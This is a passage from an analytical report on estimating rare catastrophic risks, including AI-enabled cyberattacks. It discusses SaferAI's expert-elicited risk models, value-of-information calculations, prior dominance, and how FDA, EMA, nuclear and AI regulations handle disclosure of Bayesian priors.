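SaferAI's defenders can point to the errors and disagreements that its detailed approach exposes. Anyone can check the number of gangs or recalculate their attempts from the LockBit record, which would be impossible if SaferAI had published only a total. The approach also showed that human and simulated experts agreed about probabilities but differed about quantities. Although many of the cyber baselines involve guesswork, they start from real attacks, while an unprecedented catastrophe has no comparable record.

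SaferAI also tested its review process. It changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to an expert reviewer.

| Attack step | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 90% | a little high |
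| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | unlikely to be a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The reviewer questioned all three false values and leaned towards the originals each time. This is encouraging, but the test was small, he knew the scenario might contain false values, and the changes were large, from 20 to 65 percentage points. Murray and colleagues do not report his comments on the nine genuine values, so we cannot tell how often he would have objected to a genuine one.

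His response to the first value also shows that a reviewer can make an estimate more precise without new data. He suggested a range of 40% to 80% but cited no new evidence for it. That range would be equivalent to about 15 observed attempts, more than three times as many as the original range.

Critics argue that experts might do as well or better if analysts asked them directly for the total annual damage, because they could then allow for reactions that SaferAI's formula leaves out. For example, more criminals will attempt attacks if they become more profitable. If losses rise, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest targets will already have been hit. The critics also doubt that agreement on narrow questions is a strength, because experts who agree on every input but not on the total must disagree with how the model combines the inputs.

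SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked for a total may each imagine a different kind of attack. They also want to know which factors drive the risk, which a total cannot show. They accept that the benefit of better inputs could be lost when the model combines them. Modelling the links between factors would require experts to estimate those links too, and ten factors form 45 pairs.

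The companion paper on the method acknowledges a similar trade-off. Detailed questions reveal how an attack works, but they can miss routes that an expert would allow for when judging the attack as a whole. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when the choice of parts would introduce more error than the split removes.

The critics' argument is strong where attackers and defenders react to each other, because SaferAI's formula holds defences fixed and treats the factors as independent. But an expert's total may not include those reactions either, and nobody can check whether it does without the intermediate figures. SaferAI's researchers would like to use both methods and compare the results, but have so far lacked the time and money.

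A fair comparison would also need outcomes. One panel could forecast the number of successful ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies in the coming year, while another estimated the number of gangs, their attempts and their success rate. A year later, analysts could adjust the recorded number for unreported attacks and compare both forecasts with it. This isn't practical for an epidemic with an estimated risk of 0.3% per year.

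## Which measurements are worth making?

Waiting for outcomes is a poor way to check an estimate of a very rare event, but analysts can often measure something else. Value-of-information analysis, a branch of decision theory, helps them choose what to measure by estimating the value of a measurement before anyone makes it. It rests on the principle that data are worth collecting only if some possible result would change a decision.

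### Three measures

Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define three measures. Each is the average benefit of deciding after learning something, minus the benefit of deciding now. Let NB(a, θ) be the net benefit of action a when the uncertain quantities equal θ, and let E be the average over the current distribution.

- **Expected value of perfect information (EVPI)**, from learning every uncertain quantity exactly:

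EVPI = E[max over a of NB(a, θ)] − max over a of E[NB(a, θ)]

- **Expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI)**, from learning one quantity φ exactly:

EVPPI = E[max over a of E(NB(a, θ) given φ)] − max over a of E[NB(a, θ)]

- **Expected value of sample information (EVSI)**, from collecting a particular data set Z:

EVSI = E[max over a of E(NB(a, θ) given Z)] − max over a of E[NB(a, θ)]

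A study is worth doing if its EVSI exceeds its cost. No study of a quantity can be worth more than that quantity's EVPPI.

The calculation should leave out randomness that no study can remove. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing a protection system without knowing the largest load it will face. Foreseeing that load would be worth €1.88 million, but learning everything that research could in principle reveal would be worth only €0.92 million. Likewise, for an accident, the analyst should calculate the value of knowing the rate rather than the value of knowing whether an accident will happen next year.

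### A safeguard against the severe accident

Suppose a severe accident would cost $10 billion and a safeguard that prevents it costs $2.5 million a year. The safeguard is worth adopting if the expected accident rate exceeds 2.5 in 10,000 per year, the ratio of the two costs. In *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021) analyse the same kind of choice, between accepting a system and strengthening it.

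The experts' prior, with half a pseudo-event in 5,000 pseudo-years, has a mean of 1 in 10,000 per year, so the operator does without the safeguard. There is an 11% chance that the true rate is above the threshold, which would make this decision wrong. Averaging the avoidable loss over the prior gives an EVPI of about $191,000 for each year the decision covers.

The next table shows what ten years of observation could contribute.

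| Accidents in ten years | Probability | Posterior mean (per 10,000 years) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.998 | no safeguard |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.99 | safeguard |
| 2 or more | 0.00015% | 4.99 or more | safeguard |

Ten years without an accident would not change the operator's decision. One accident would reverse it, and the operator would then gain the difference between 2.99 and 2.5 in 10,000, or about $494,000 a year. Multiplying this by the 0.1% probability of one accident, and adding a little for two or more, gives an EVSI of about $500 a year. Ten years of observation are therefore worth about 0.3% as much as perfect information, and all of that value comes from cases in which an accident costing at least $10 billion occurs.

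This is prior dominance stated as a decision problem. The low figure does not come from an unlucky choice of threshold, because no threshold raises the share above about 0.4%. If the threshold were 0.999 in 10,000, just below the prior mean, the operator would adopt the safeguard now and drop it after a quiet decade. The data would then have a 99.9% chance of changing the decision, but they would be worth only about $1,000 a year because the two options would cost nearly the same. (Straub and colleagues' 2025 paper offers the probability of a changed decision as an alternative measure, which would be misleading here.)

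A century of observation would capture 2.4% of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Capturing about half would take 5,000 years, which is the prior's effective sample size.

### How to compute the value of a sample

For a single rate with a gamma prior, the EVSI is a short sum over possible counts. In larger models, the direct method simulates many data sets and runs a full Bayesian update on each, which can take weeks. Kunst, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently*, compare four faster methods. The regression method is the easiest to follow:

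1. Draw many sets of parameters from the prior and calculate the net benefit of each action for each set.
2. Simulate one data set from each set of parameters and summarise it, for example by the number of events and the time at risk.
3. Regress the net benefits on the summaries. The fitted values estimate what each action would be worth after seeing those data.
4. Take the best action for each data set, average the results, and subtract the value of the best action today.

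This is harder for rare events because only about ten of 10,000 simulated decades would contain a severe accident, so the regression would have almost no information about the outcome that matters.

Importance sampling reweights the original draws by how well they fit each simulated data set. Moment matching reruns the model for 30 to 50 simulated studies and uses the average fall in variance.

The fourth method, Gaussian approximation, uses the prior's effective sample size. If the prior is worth n₀ observations and the study would add n, the posterior mean varies from one possible data set to another with a variance n/(n + n₀) times that of the prior. The analyst therefore draws parameters from the prior, pulls each towards the mean by a factor of √(n/(n + n₀)), and treats the results as the posterior means that the study might produce. (Kunst and colleagues' instructions omit the square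 root, which makes the spread too small.)

Li, Jalal and Heath (2025), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation*, give a quick way to estimate n₀ for priors not expressed as counts. They regress simulated parameters on simulated data and compare the variance of the fitted values with the prior variance. For a gamma prior with a pseudo-exposure of 100, their estimate was 98.8 and took under a second, compared with 25 minutes for repeated Bayesian updates.

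For the severe accident, however, the Gaussian approximation fails badly. It gives the distribution of the posterior mean the correct variance but the wrong shape. The mean almost always stays near 1 in 10,000 and very occasionally jumps to 3 in 10,000. The approximation replaces that jump with a smooth, narrow distribution that hardly ever reaches the threshold, so the calculated value of the ten years is less than a cent instead of $500. Kunst and colleagues warn that the method can be inaccurate when the prior effective sample size is small. The prior here contains only half an event, but an analyst who saw its size given as 5,000 years would not expect a problem.

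### Measuring a step instead of the disaster

Many risk models, including the AI cyber models, multiply several factors. Watching for the final harm reveals little because it is rare, but one of the factors may be common enough to test.

Suppose the disaster is now a cyberattack, with the same costs and the same expected rate of 1 in 10,000 per year. The rate is the product of three independent factors:

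- **Serious attempts:** 0.01 per year, from a gamma prior with two pseudo-attempts in 200 pseudo-years.
- **Success at the technical stage:** 20%, from a Beta(1, 4) prior.
- **Successful attacks that cause a disaster:** 5%, from a Beta(1, 19) prior.

The next table compares the value of knowing each factor exactly with the value of a measurement someone could make. All values are per year, and each measurement is treated as evidence about its own factor only.

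| Factor | Value of knowing it exactly | Feasible measurement | Value of that measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | $23,600 | count attempts for ten years | about $10 |
| Technical success | $31,300 | run 20 realistic tests | $19,600 |
| Share causing disaster | $69,200 | record outcomes of attacks for ten years | under $1 |

The share of attacks that cause a disaster is the most valuable factor to know, but there would be little data to estimate it from, because the model's expected rate is only one successful attack every 500 years. Counting attempts is also nearly worthless, because only four or more attempts in ten years would reverse the decision. The 20 tests would reverse it if at least 12 succeeded, which has a probability of 4.7%. They provide more than 60% of the value of knowing the technical success rate.

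Watching for the disaster itself for ten years would be worth about $2,200 a year, because one disaster would raise the estimates of all three factors. The tests are worth almost nine times as much, and a laboratory could finish them in weeks.

An analyst should therefore use the EVPPI to identify which factors could justify a study, then use the EVSI minus the cost to choose among the available studies. Ranking by EVPPI alone would have directed the money to the factor that nobody can measure.

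### Why ranking by variance can mislead

Analysts more often rank inputs by the first-order Sobol' index, the share of the variance in a model's output that learning one input is expected to remove. This is the right measure if the aim is an accurate estimate and the penalty grows with the square of the error, but it can be badly wrong if the aim is to make a decision.

Straub and colleagues' 2025 paper describes the choice between three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. A model with inputs from expert elicitation calculates the probability that erosion will expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising has a large Sobol' index at every site, but its information value is zero because the same site has the lowest probability of exposure whatever the rate is. The other inputs also have an information value of zero, so on this criterion the choice needs no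 further research.

Their other case is a flood basin on the Danube, with expected benefits of €48.5 million and costs of €41.8 million. Uncertainty about indirect flood damage had a Sobol' index of 0.34 and an information value of €215,000, compared with 0.05 and €200 for the height of the dikes. When the researchers lowered the discount rate from 2% to 1%, the Sobol' indices did not change, but the basin became so clearly worthwhile that all the information values fell to practically zero.

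The ranking also depends on the decision threshold. Straub and colleagues (2021) consider a column that may fail under load. If strengthening the column costs a tenth as much as failure, learning the axial force is worth about three times as much as learning either of the two bending moments. But if strengthening costs a thousandth as much as failure, the axial force is worth less than half as much as either moment. An analyst with no specific decision in mind can report the values for a range of thresholds.

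A threshold can also discourage measurement. According to the 2021 paper, an operator whose estimate is just inside a safety limit may prefer not to learn more, because a bad result would force an expensive repair. A regulator should therefore not leave the choice of measurements entirely to the operator.

### Has anyone done this for AI?

A limited search found no published value-of-information calculation for an AI risk parameter or for a choice between AI evaluations. In their methods paper, Murray and colleagues agree that assessment effort should go where information is most valuable, and they propose using sensitivity analysis and expert disagreement to identify the parameters to study. Those methods show where uncertainty is large, but to calculate the value of information, an analyst also needs a decision rule, such as a developer delaying a release if expected damage exceeds a certain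 level.

A related idea has appeared in European policy. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office and judges an evaluation by its "informational value", or how much it reveals about the risk. A test has little informational value if models already pass it easily or if it is too hard to register progress. The formal analysis supports this, since a result that everyone can predict will not change a decision.

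The same paper recommends that cyber evaluations reflect the noisy inputs, incomplete information and human behaviour of real operations. In the cyberattack example, suppose there is a 25% chance that the 20 tests reveal nothing about real attacks. Reversing the decision would then take 15 successes instead of 12, and the value of the tests would fall from $19,600 to $3,600. With a 50% chance, all 20 tests would have to succeed, and the value would be about $9. Making a test more realistic can therefore be a better investment than running it more often.

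### What if the prior is wrong?

These calculations use the prior that is in doubt. An overconfident prior makes new data look worthless, so an expert's mistaken judgment can seem to justify not checking it. The problem occurs even where data are plentiful. In *Value of Information*, a paper on estimating undiagnosed HIV infections, removing one data source and its strong prior assumptions raised the estimate from 804 people to 5,149 and made its standard deviation ten times larger.

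The usual reply is to repeat the calculation under other priors, as Jackson, Johnson and colleagues recommend when the choice of research might depend on how uncertainty is expressed. The next table shows the results for the safeguard. The lognormal prior has the same 90% range as the experts' gamma prior. The mixtures add a vague component with half a pseudo-event in 50 pseudo-years, in case the experts are wrong.

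| Prior | Mean (per 10,000 years) | Decision now | EVPI per year | EVSI of ten years, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' gamma | 1.0 | no safeguard | $191,000 | $500 |
| Lognormal | 1.1 | no safeguard | $630,000 | $55,000 |
| Mixture, 1% vague | 2.0 | no safeguard | $1.17 million | $238,000 |
| Mixture, 5% vague | 6.0 | safeguard | $1.62 million | $0 |

A 1% chance that the experts are wrong makes the ten-year record almost 500 times as valuable. With a 5% chance, the record is worth nothing again, this time because the operator should adopt the safeguard immediately and it would take about 61 accident-free years to justify dropping it.

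The reply therefore gives no single trustworthy figure, because the value of observation depends mainly on how likely the experts' argument is to fail. This suggests investigating the argument directly. Learning whether it holds would be worth about $975,000 a year under the 1% mixture, more than four times the value of the ten-year record, and about $1.4 million under the 5% mixture. A real review would be worth less because it would not settle the question completely, but independent engineers could start looking for flaws in the argument without waiting for an accident.

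## What must be disclosed about a prior to a regulator?

A regulator cannot tell from a risk estimate alone how much of it comes from judgment, so the company has to disclose the prior, its strength and what the estimate would be under a different prior. Drug regulators have made the most detailed requests for such disclosure, but so far only as recommendations.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It mainly covers trials in which a Bayesian analysis provides the primary evidence that a drug works. The prior often comes from earlier trials, and statisticians call this use of outside data "borrowing". For example, in 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, with support from an analysis that combined a late-stage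 trial with an earlier one.

The FDA is concerned about what this report calls prior dominance. If a company used adult results at full strength as the prior for a children's trial, the adult evidence could meet the usual standard for success before any child was treated. It would then often overwhelm the children's results, whatever they were. The FDA therefore asks companies to justify how much they borrow and to document the prior's influence. Before the trial, they should provide:

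- the estimate based on the prior alone, which is usually the prior mean
- the prior's effective sample size across the whole plausible range of outcomes, including its maximum and mean
- the same measures for a minimally informative prior, for comparison
- a plan for sensitivity analyses with other reasonable priors
- a description of every source they used or excluded, including evidence that the drug may not work.

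After the trial, the company should recalculate the effective sample size if the amount borrowed depends on the data. It should also show the results with more and less borrowing. The draft is less consistent about prior-data conflict. One passage says measures of conflict "may be useful", but the list of what a final report should contain includes an assessment of conflict. In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended, not required.

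The next table applies these requests to the placebo group in the secukinumab trial and to the severe accident.

| | Placebo response | Severe accident (per 10,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| New data | 1 response in 6 patients | no accident in 10 years |
| Estimate from the prior alone | 26% | 1.00 |
| Estimate after the data | 24% | 0.998 |
| Prior effective sample size | 43 patients | 5,000 years |
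| Prior's share of the total sample size | 88% | 99.8% |
| Estimate with a Jeffreys prior | 21% | 500 |
| Estimate with the prior at a tenth of its strength | 20% | 0.98 |

The prior provides most of the information in both cases. But the placebo prior summarises data from 513 patients, and the estimate is similar without it, whereas the accident estimate is 500 times higher without the experts' prior.

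The last row shows how a sensitivity analysis can mislead. One such analysis, which the FDA gives as an example, is to vary the strength of borrowing. For the severe accident, weakening the prior while keeping its mean the same barely changes the estimate, so a company that varied only the strength could report that its estimate was robust.

### Why the FDA does not measure borrowing by false positives

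The type I error rate is the probability of concluding from a trial that an ineffective drug works. Drug trials usually limit it to 2.5%. Borrowing favourable data tends to raise it, and some statisticians have proposed measuring the prior's influence by the size of the increase.

The FDA recommends against this for two reasons. First, a company that borrows evidence of a benefit assumes the evidence is relevant, so it is inconsistent to judge the borrowing only in the case where the drug has no effect. Second, some priors lose influence when they conflict with the data. They borrow little when the drug appears not to work, so the error rate in the no-effect case doesn't show how much they borrow when the drug does appear to work.

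The chance that an ineffective drug is declared a success depends on where the prior is centred as well as on its strength. Suppose a trial provides 200 measurements of a drug's effect, and the prior carries as much information as 50 more. The company declares success if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%. If the prior is centred on a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations of a single measurement, an ineffective drug will succeed about 13% of the time. If it is centred on no benefit, the figure is 1.4%, lower than the 2.5% with no borrowing.

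The FDA still accepts a limit on type I error as a standard for success, especially in trials that use Bayesian methods to make the design flexible rather than to borrow data. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), most successful Bayesian submissions so far have controlled this error rate. If the company and the FDA agree that a trial does not need to control it, the company can base success directly on the posterior probability that the drug works.

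Some statisticians would prefer to drop the error limit. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) recounts Frank Harrell's objection that decision-makers need the probability that a drug works given the data, not a long-run error rate. His argument is good when the prior is sound. But any error in the prior carries over into the posterior probability, so a regulator who gives up the error limit needs fuller disclosure of the prior.

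### What the FDA wants to know about mixture priors

The FDA describes mixture priors as a simple way to borrow less when the new data disagree with the old. It interprets each weight as the probability that a source applies to the new trial, and says the main difficulty is choosing the weights. The company has to set them in advance.

The effective sample size of a mixture prior changes with the data, which is one reason to report it for a range of outcomes. In its comment letter, the American Association for Cancer Research asked the FDA to clarify how to estimate effective sample size for robust mixture priors and what the agency expects when companies specify the mixture weights in advance (AACR, 2026).

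The earlier mixture for the severe accident gave the vague part a 5% weight. The experts were more confident there than in the table above, so their part has an effective sample size of 50,000 years instead of 5,000. The vague part's is 50 years. Moment matching gives the whole prior an effective sample size of about 41 years, which correctly predicts that ten years without an accident will lower the estimate by a fifth. Most of the estimate comes from two judgments, the 5% weight and the vague part's mean, but a regulator who saw only the 41-year figure might think the estimate involved little judgment. A company should therefore disclose the weight, mean and effective sample size of each part.

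### Objections to the draft

The FDA asked for comments on its draft guidance by March 13, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The guidance does not appear to have been finalised since, and Penn still cited it as a draft in October. The bayprior package already produces a prior report with a checklist based on the draft.

Most commenters supported the FDA's draft guidance, but several thought its requirements were excessive. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, feared that the requirements for priors and sensitivity analyses would discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. It wanted the documentation requirements to be no heavier than those for conventional trials. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, another trade group, argued that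 noninformative priors contain less information and so need less justification.

This second argument is reasonable for a trial with hundreds of patients, where the data outweigh such a prior. It fails for rare events, where the half-event that a Jeffreys prior adds can supply the whole estimate. The FDA warns that these priors can have a large effect when the data contain little information about a quantity.

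The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) had the opposite complaint about expert judgment, that there was too little guidance. The FDA mentions formal elicitation mainly as a way to agree on how much to borrow. The AACR asked how companies should run an elicitation, document it, turn the answers into a prior and handle disagreement between experts. Those questions matter most when there are no earlier trials to borrow from.

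### European medicines guidance

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has not yet decided what companies must disclose about a prior. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists questions for future guidance, including how much weight the prior carries relative to the trial data and which sensitivity analyses companies should run. The EMA plans to publish a draft in September 2027 and a final version in June 2028. Until then, companies have mainly scattered advice on topics such as children's trials and one sentence in a 1998 international guideline, which allows Bayesian methods if the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are "sufficiently robust".

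Two of the EMA's proposed topics go further than the FDA's list. One is a tipping-point analysis, which would identify the priors that lead to approval so that reviewers can judge whether those priors are plausible. The other is the risk of counting the same evidence twice, for example if a later review combines a trial's Bayesian result with the earlier trials that supplied its prior.

Regulators can also reach different conclusions from the same disclosure. *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025), the summary report of an EMA meeting in June 2025, describes a discussion of a Bayesian result that the FDA had accepted and the EMA had not. Participants thought the two agencies might differ in how far they trusted the prior information. Another speaker pointed out that borrowing does not inherently increase a trial's power to detect a real benefit if the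 regulator strictly enforces the limit on type I error.

China's medicines regulator also issued guidance on Bayesian methods shortly after the FDA's draft, as the RWE Collaborative (2026), a group at Duke University, noted in its comments.

### Nuclear practice

US nuclear analysts follow a standard for probabilistic risk assessment from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS). When analysts update a prior with plant data, the standard requires them to check that the posterior is reasonable given the relative weight of the prior and the data. Suggested tests include looking for inconsistencies between the prior and the plant's record and finding the cause of any oddly shaped posterior, such as one with several peaks.

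This requirement comes from an industry standard, not a law. The NRC endorses the standard in a regulatory guide, which describes an acceptable approach but doesn't make it compulsory. In practice, the standard matters most when a plant's owner relies on a risk assessment to support a request to the NRC.

The check would catch some of the errors described earlier. When a gamma prior replaced the lognormal for small pipe breaks, the lower end of the posterior fell to one break in about 290 billion years. A reviewer who had been asked whether such a low rate was reasonable after 2,102 reactor-years of data would surely have objected.

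But the standard sets no numerical limit on the prior's weight. For the severe accident, the prior is worth 5,000 years of observation and the data ten, so an analyst should expect the posterior to be almost identical to the prior. The estimate would pass even if the experts were wrong by a factor of a hundred. The reviewer would have to ask separately whether the experts' evidence is really worth 5,000 years.

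Many nuclear priors are based on industry-average failure data. Before combining these data with a plant's own record, analysts should check that the record is consistent with the industry distribution. The check works when failures are only moderately rare. In the NRC's example of a plant that lost its outside power once in 9.2 years, the prior gave a 26% chance of at least one such event, so there was no conflict. Three events would have had a probability of about 1%, giving the analyst good reason to doubt that the industry distribution applied to that plant.

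### AI laws and codes

AI developers have binding duties to assess catastrophic risks, but the rules are much less specific about how to do so. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. Developers who sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply.

Measure 3.3 of the Code commits signatories to model each systemic risk they identify, using methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define this phrase and that specialists disagree on what it means. Under the next measure, developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. A developer's report to the EU's AI Office must include the results of the modelling and explain some of the assumptions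 behind it, such as how people will use the model. The developer does not have to state which inputs were observed and which an expert supplied.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. It does not require them to state a probability or use a particular method. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, will place similar duties on large developers.

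None of these rules requires disclosure of how far an estimate rests on judgment. SB 53 comes closest, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That could apply to a developer who presented an expert's guess as a measured rate, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It would not require a developer who published only an estimate to disclose the prior behind it.

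### Which requirements could carry over to AI?

Researchers can test the prior in a drug trial against data in a way that they can't for an estimate of AI catastrophe risk. Suppose a prior for a response rate has a mean of 30% and carries as much information as data from 50 patients, but the true rate is 50%. A trial with 200 patients would reveal the conflict more than 90% of the time. By contrast, ten years of observation would reveal a hundredfold error in the severe-accident rate only 9.5% of the time.

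The next table sorts the drug and nuclear requests by how useful they would be for an AI estimate with no observed events.

| Request | Source and force | Use when no event has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the prior alone | FDA, draft recommendation | High: shows whether the data changed anything |
| Sources used and excluded | FDA, draft recommendation | High: the evidence for the prior is nearly all there is to review |
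| Effective sample size | FDA, draft recommendation | High, if split into pseudo-events and pseudo-exposure |
| Result with a minimally informative prior | FDA, draft recommendation | Limited: shows how little the data establish, but is not a credible estimate |
| Posterior reasonable given the relative weights | ASME/ANS, industry standard | Low: a dominant prior passes easily |
| Conflict between prior and data | FDA, draft recommendation; nuclear data, caution | Low: the check will almost never find one |
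| Limit on type I error | FDA, optional standard for success | None in its present form: there is no trial result to declare a success |

A developer could easily meet the first request by reporting the estimate before and after testing. If the estimate was 1 in 10,000 before and 0.998 in 10,000 after, a regulator could see that the testing made almost no difference.

A developer might object to the comparison because its tests were not meant to measure how often catastrophes happen. The tests may show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, which is a good reason for a low estimate. The developer should then report how the test result changed a particular step in the risk model and who decided the size of the change. As with SaferAI's benchmarks, a test score may only determine which of the experts' existing answers is used.

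The FDA's request for sources would need the most adaptation. A drug company can give reviewers patient records from earlier trials to reanalyse, but an AI developer's prior may rest on a dozen expert interviews. The equivalent of patient records would be the interview questions, each expert's answers and reasons, and any revisions after discussion. Developers may worry that publishing this material would help attackers or discourage experts from speaking frankly. They could give it to the regulator in confidence and publish only the range of answers.

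Companies should also fix some choices in advance. The FDA wants the prior and the method for building it settled before the trial. An AI developer would also have to define the event and the exposure, because the intrusions during security tests in 2026 gave rates that differed by a factor of millions depending on what analysts counted. A developer can set these definitions without any data, and they would make the first event much easier to interpret.

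Drug companies run simulations to estimate error rates, and the FDA suggests testing a design under pessimistic assumptions as well as the expected ones. An AI developer could adapt these simulations to report how often its analysis would give the same answer if the true risk were a hundred times higher. For the severe accident and ten years of data, this would happen about 90% of the time.
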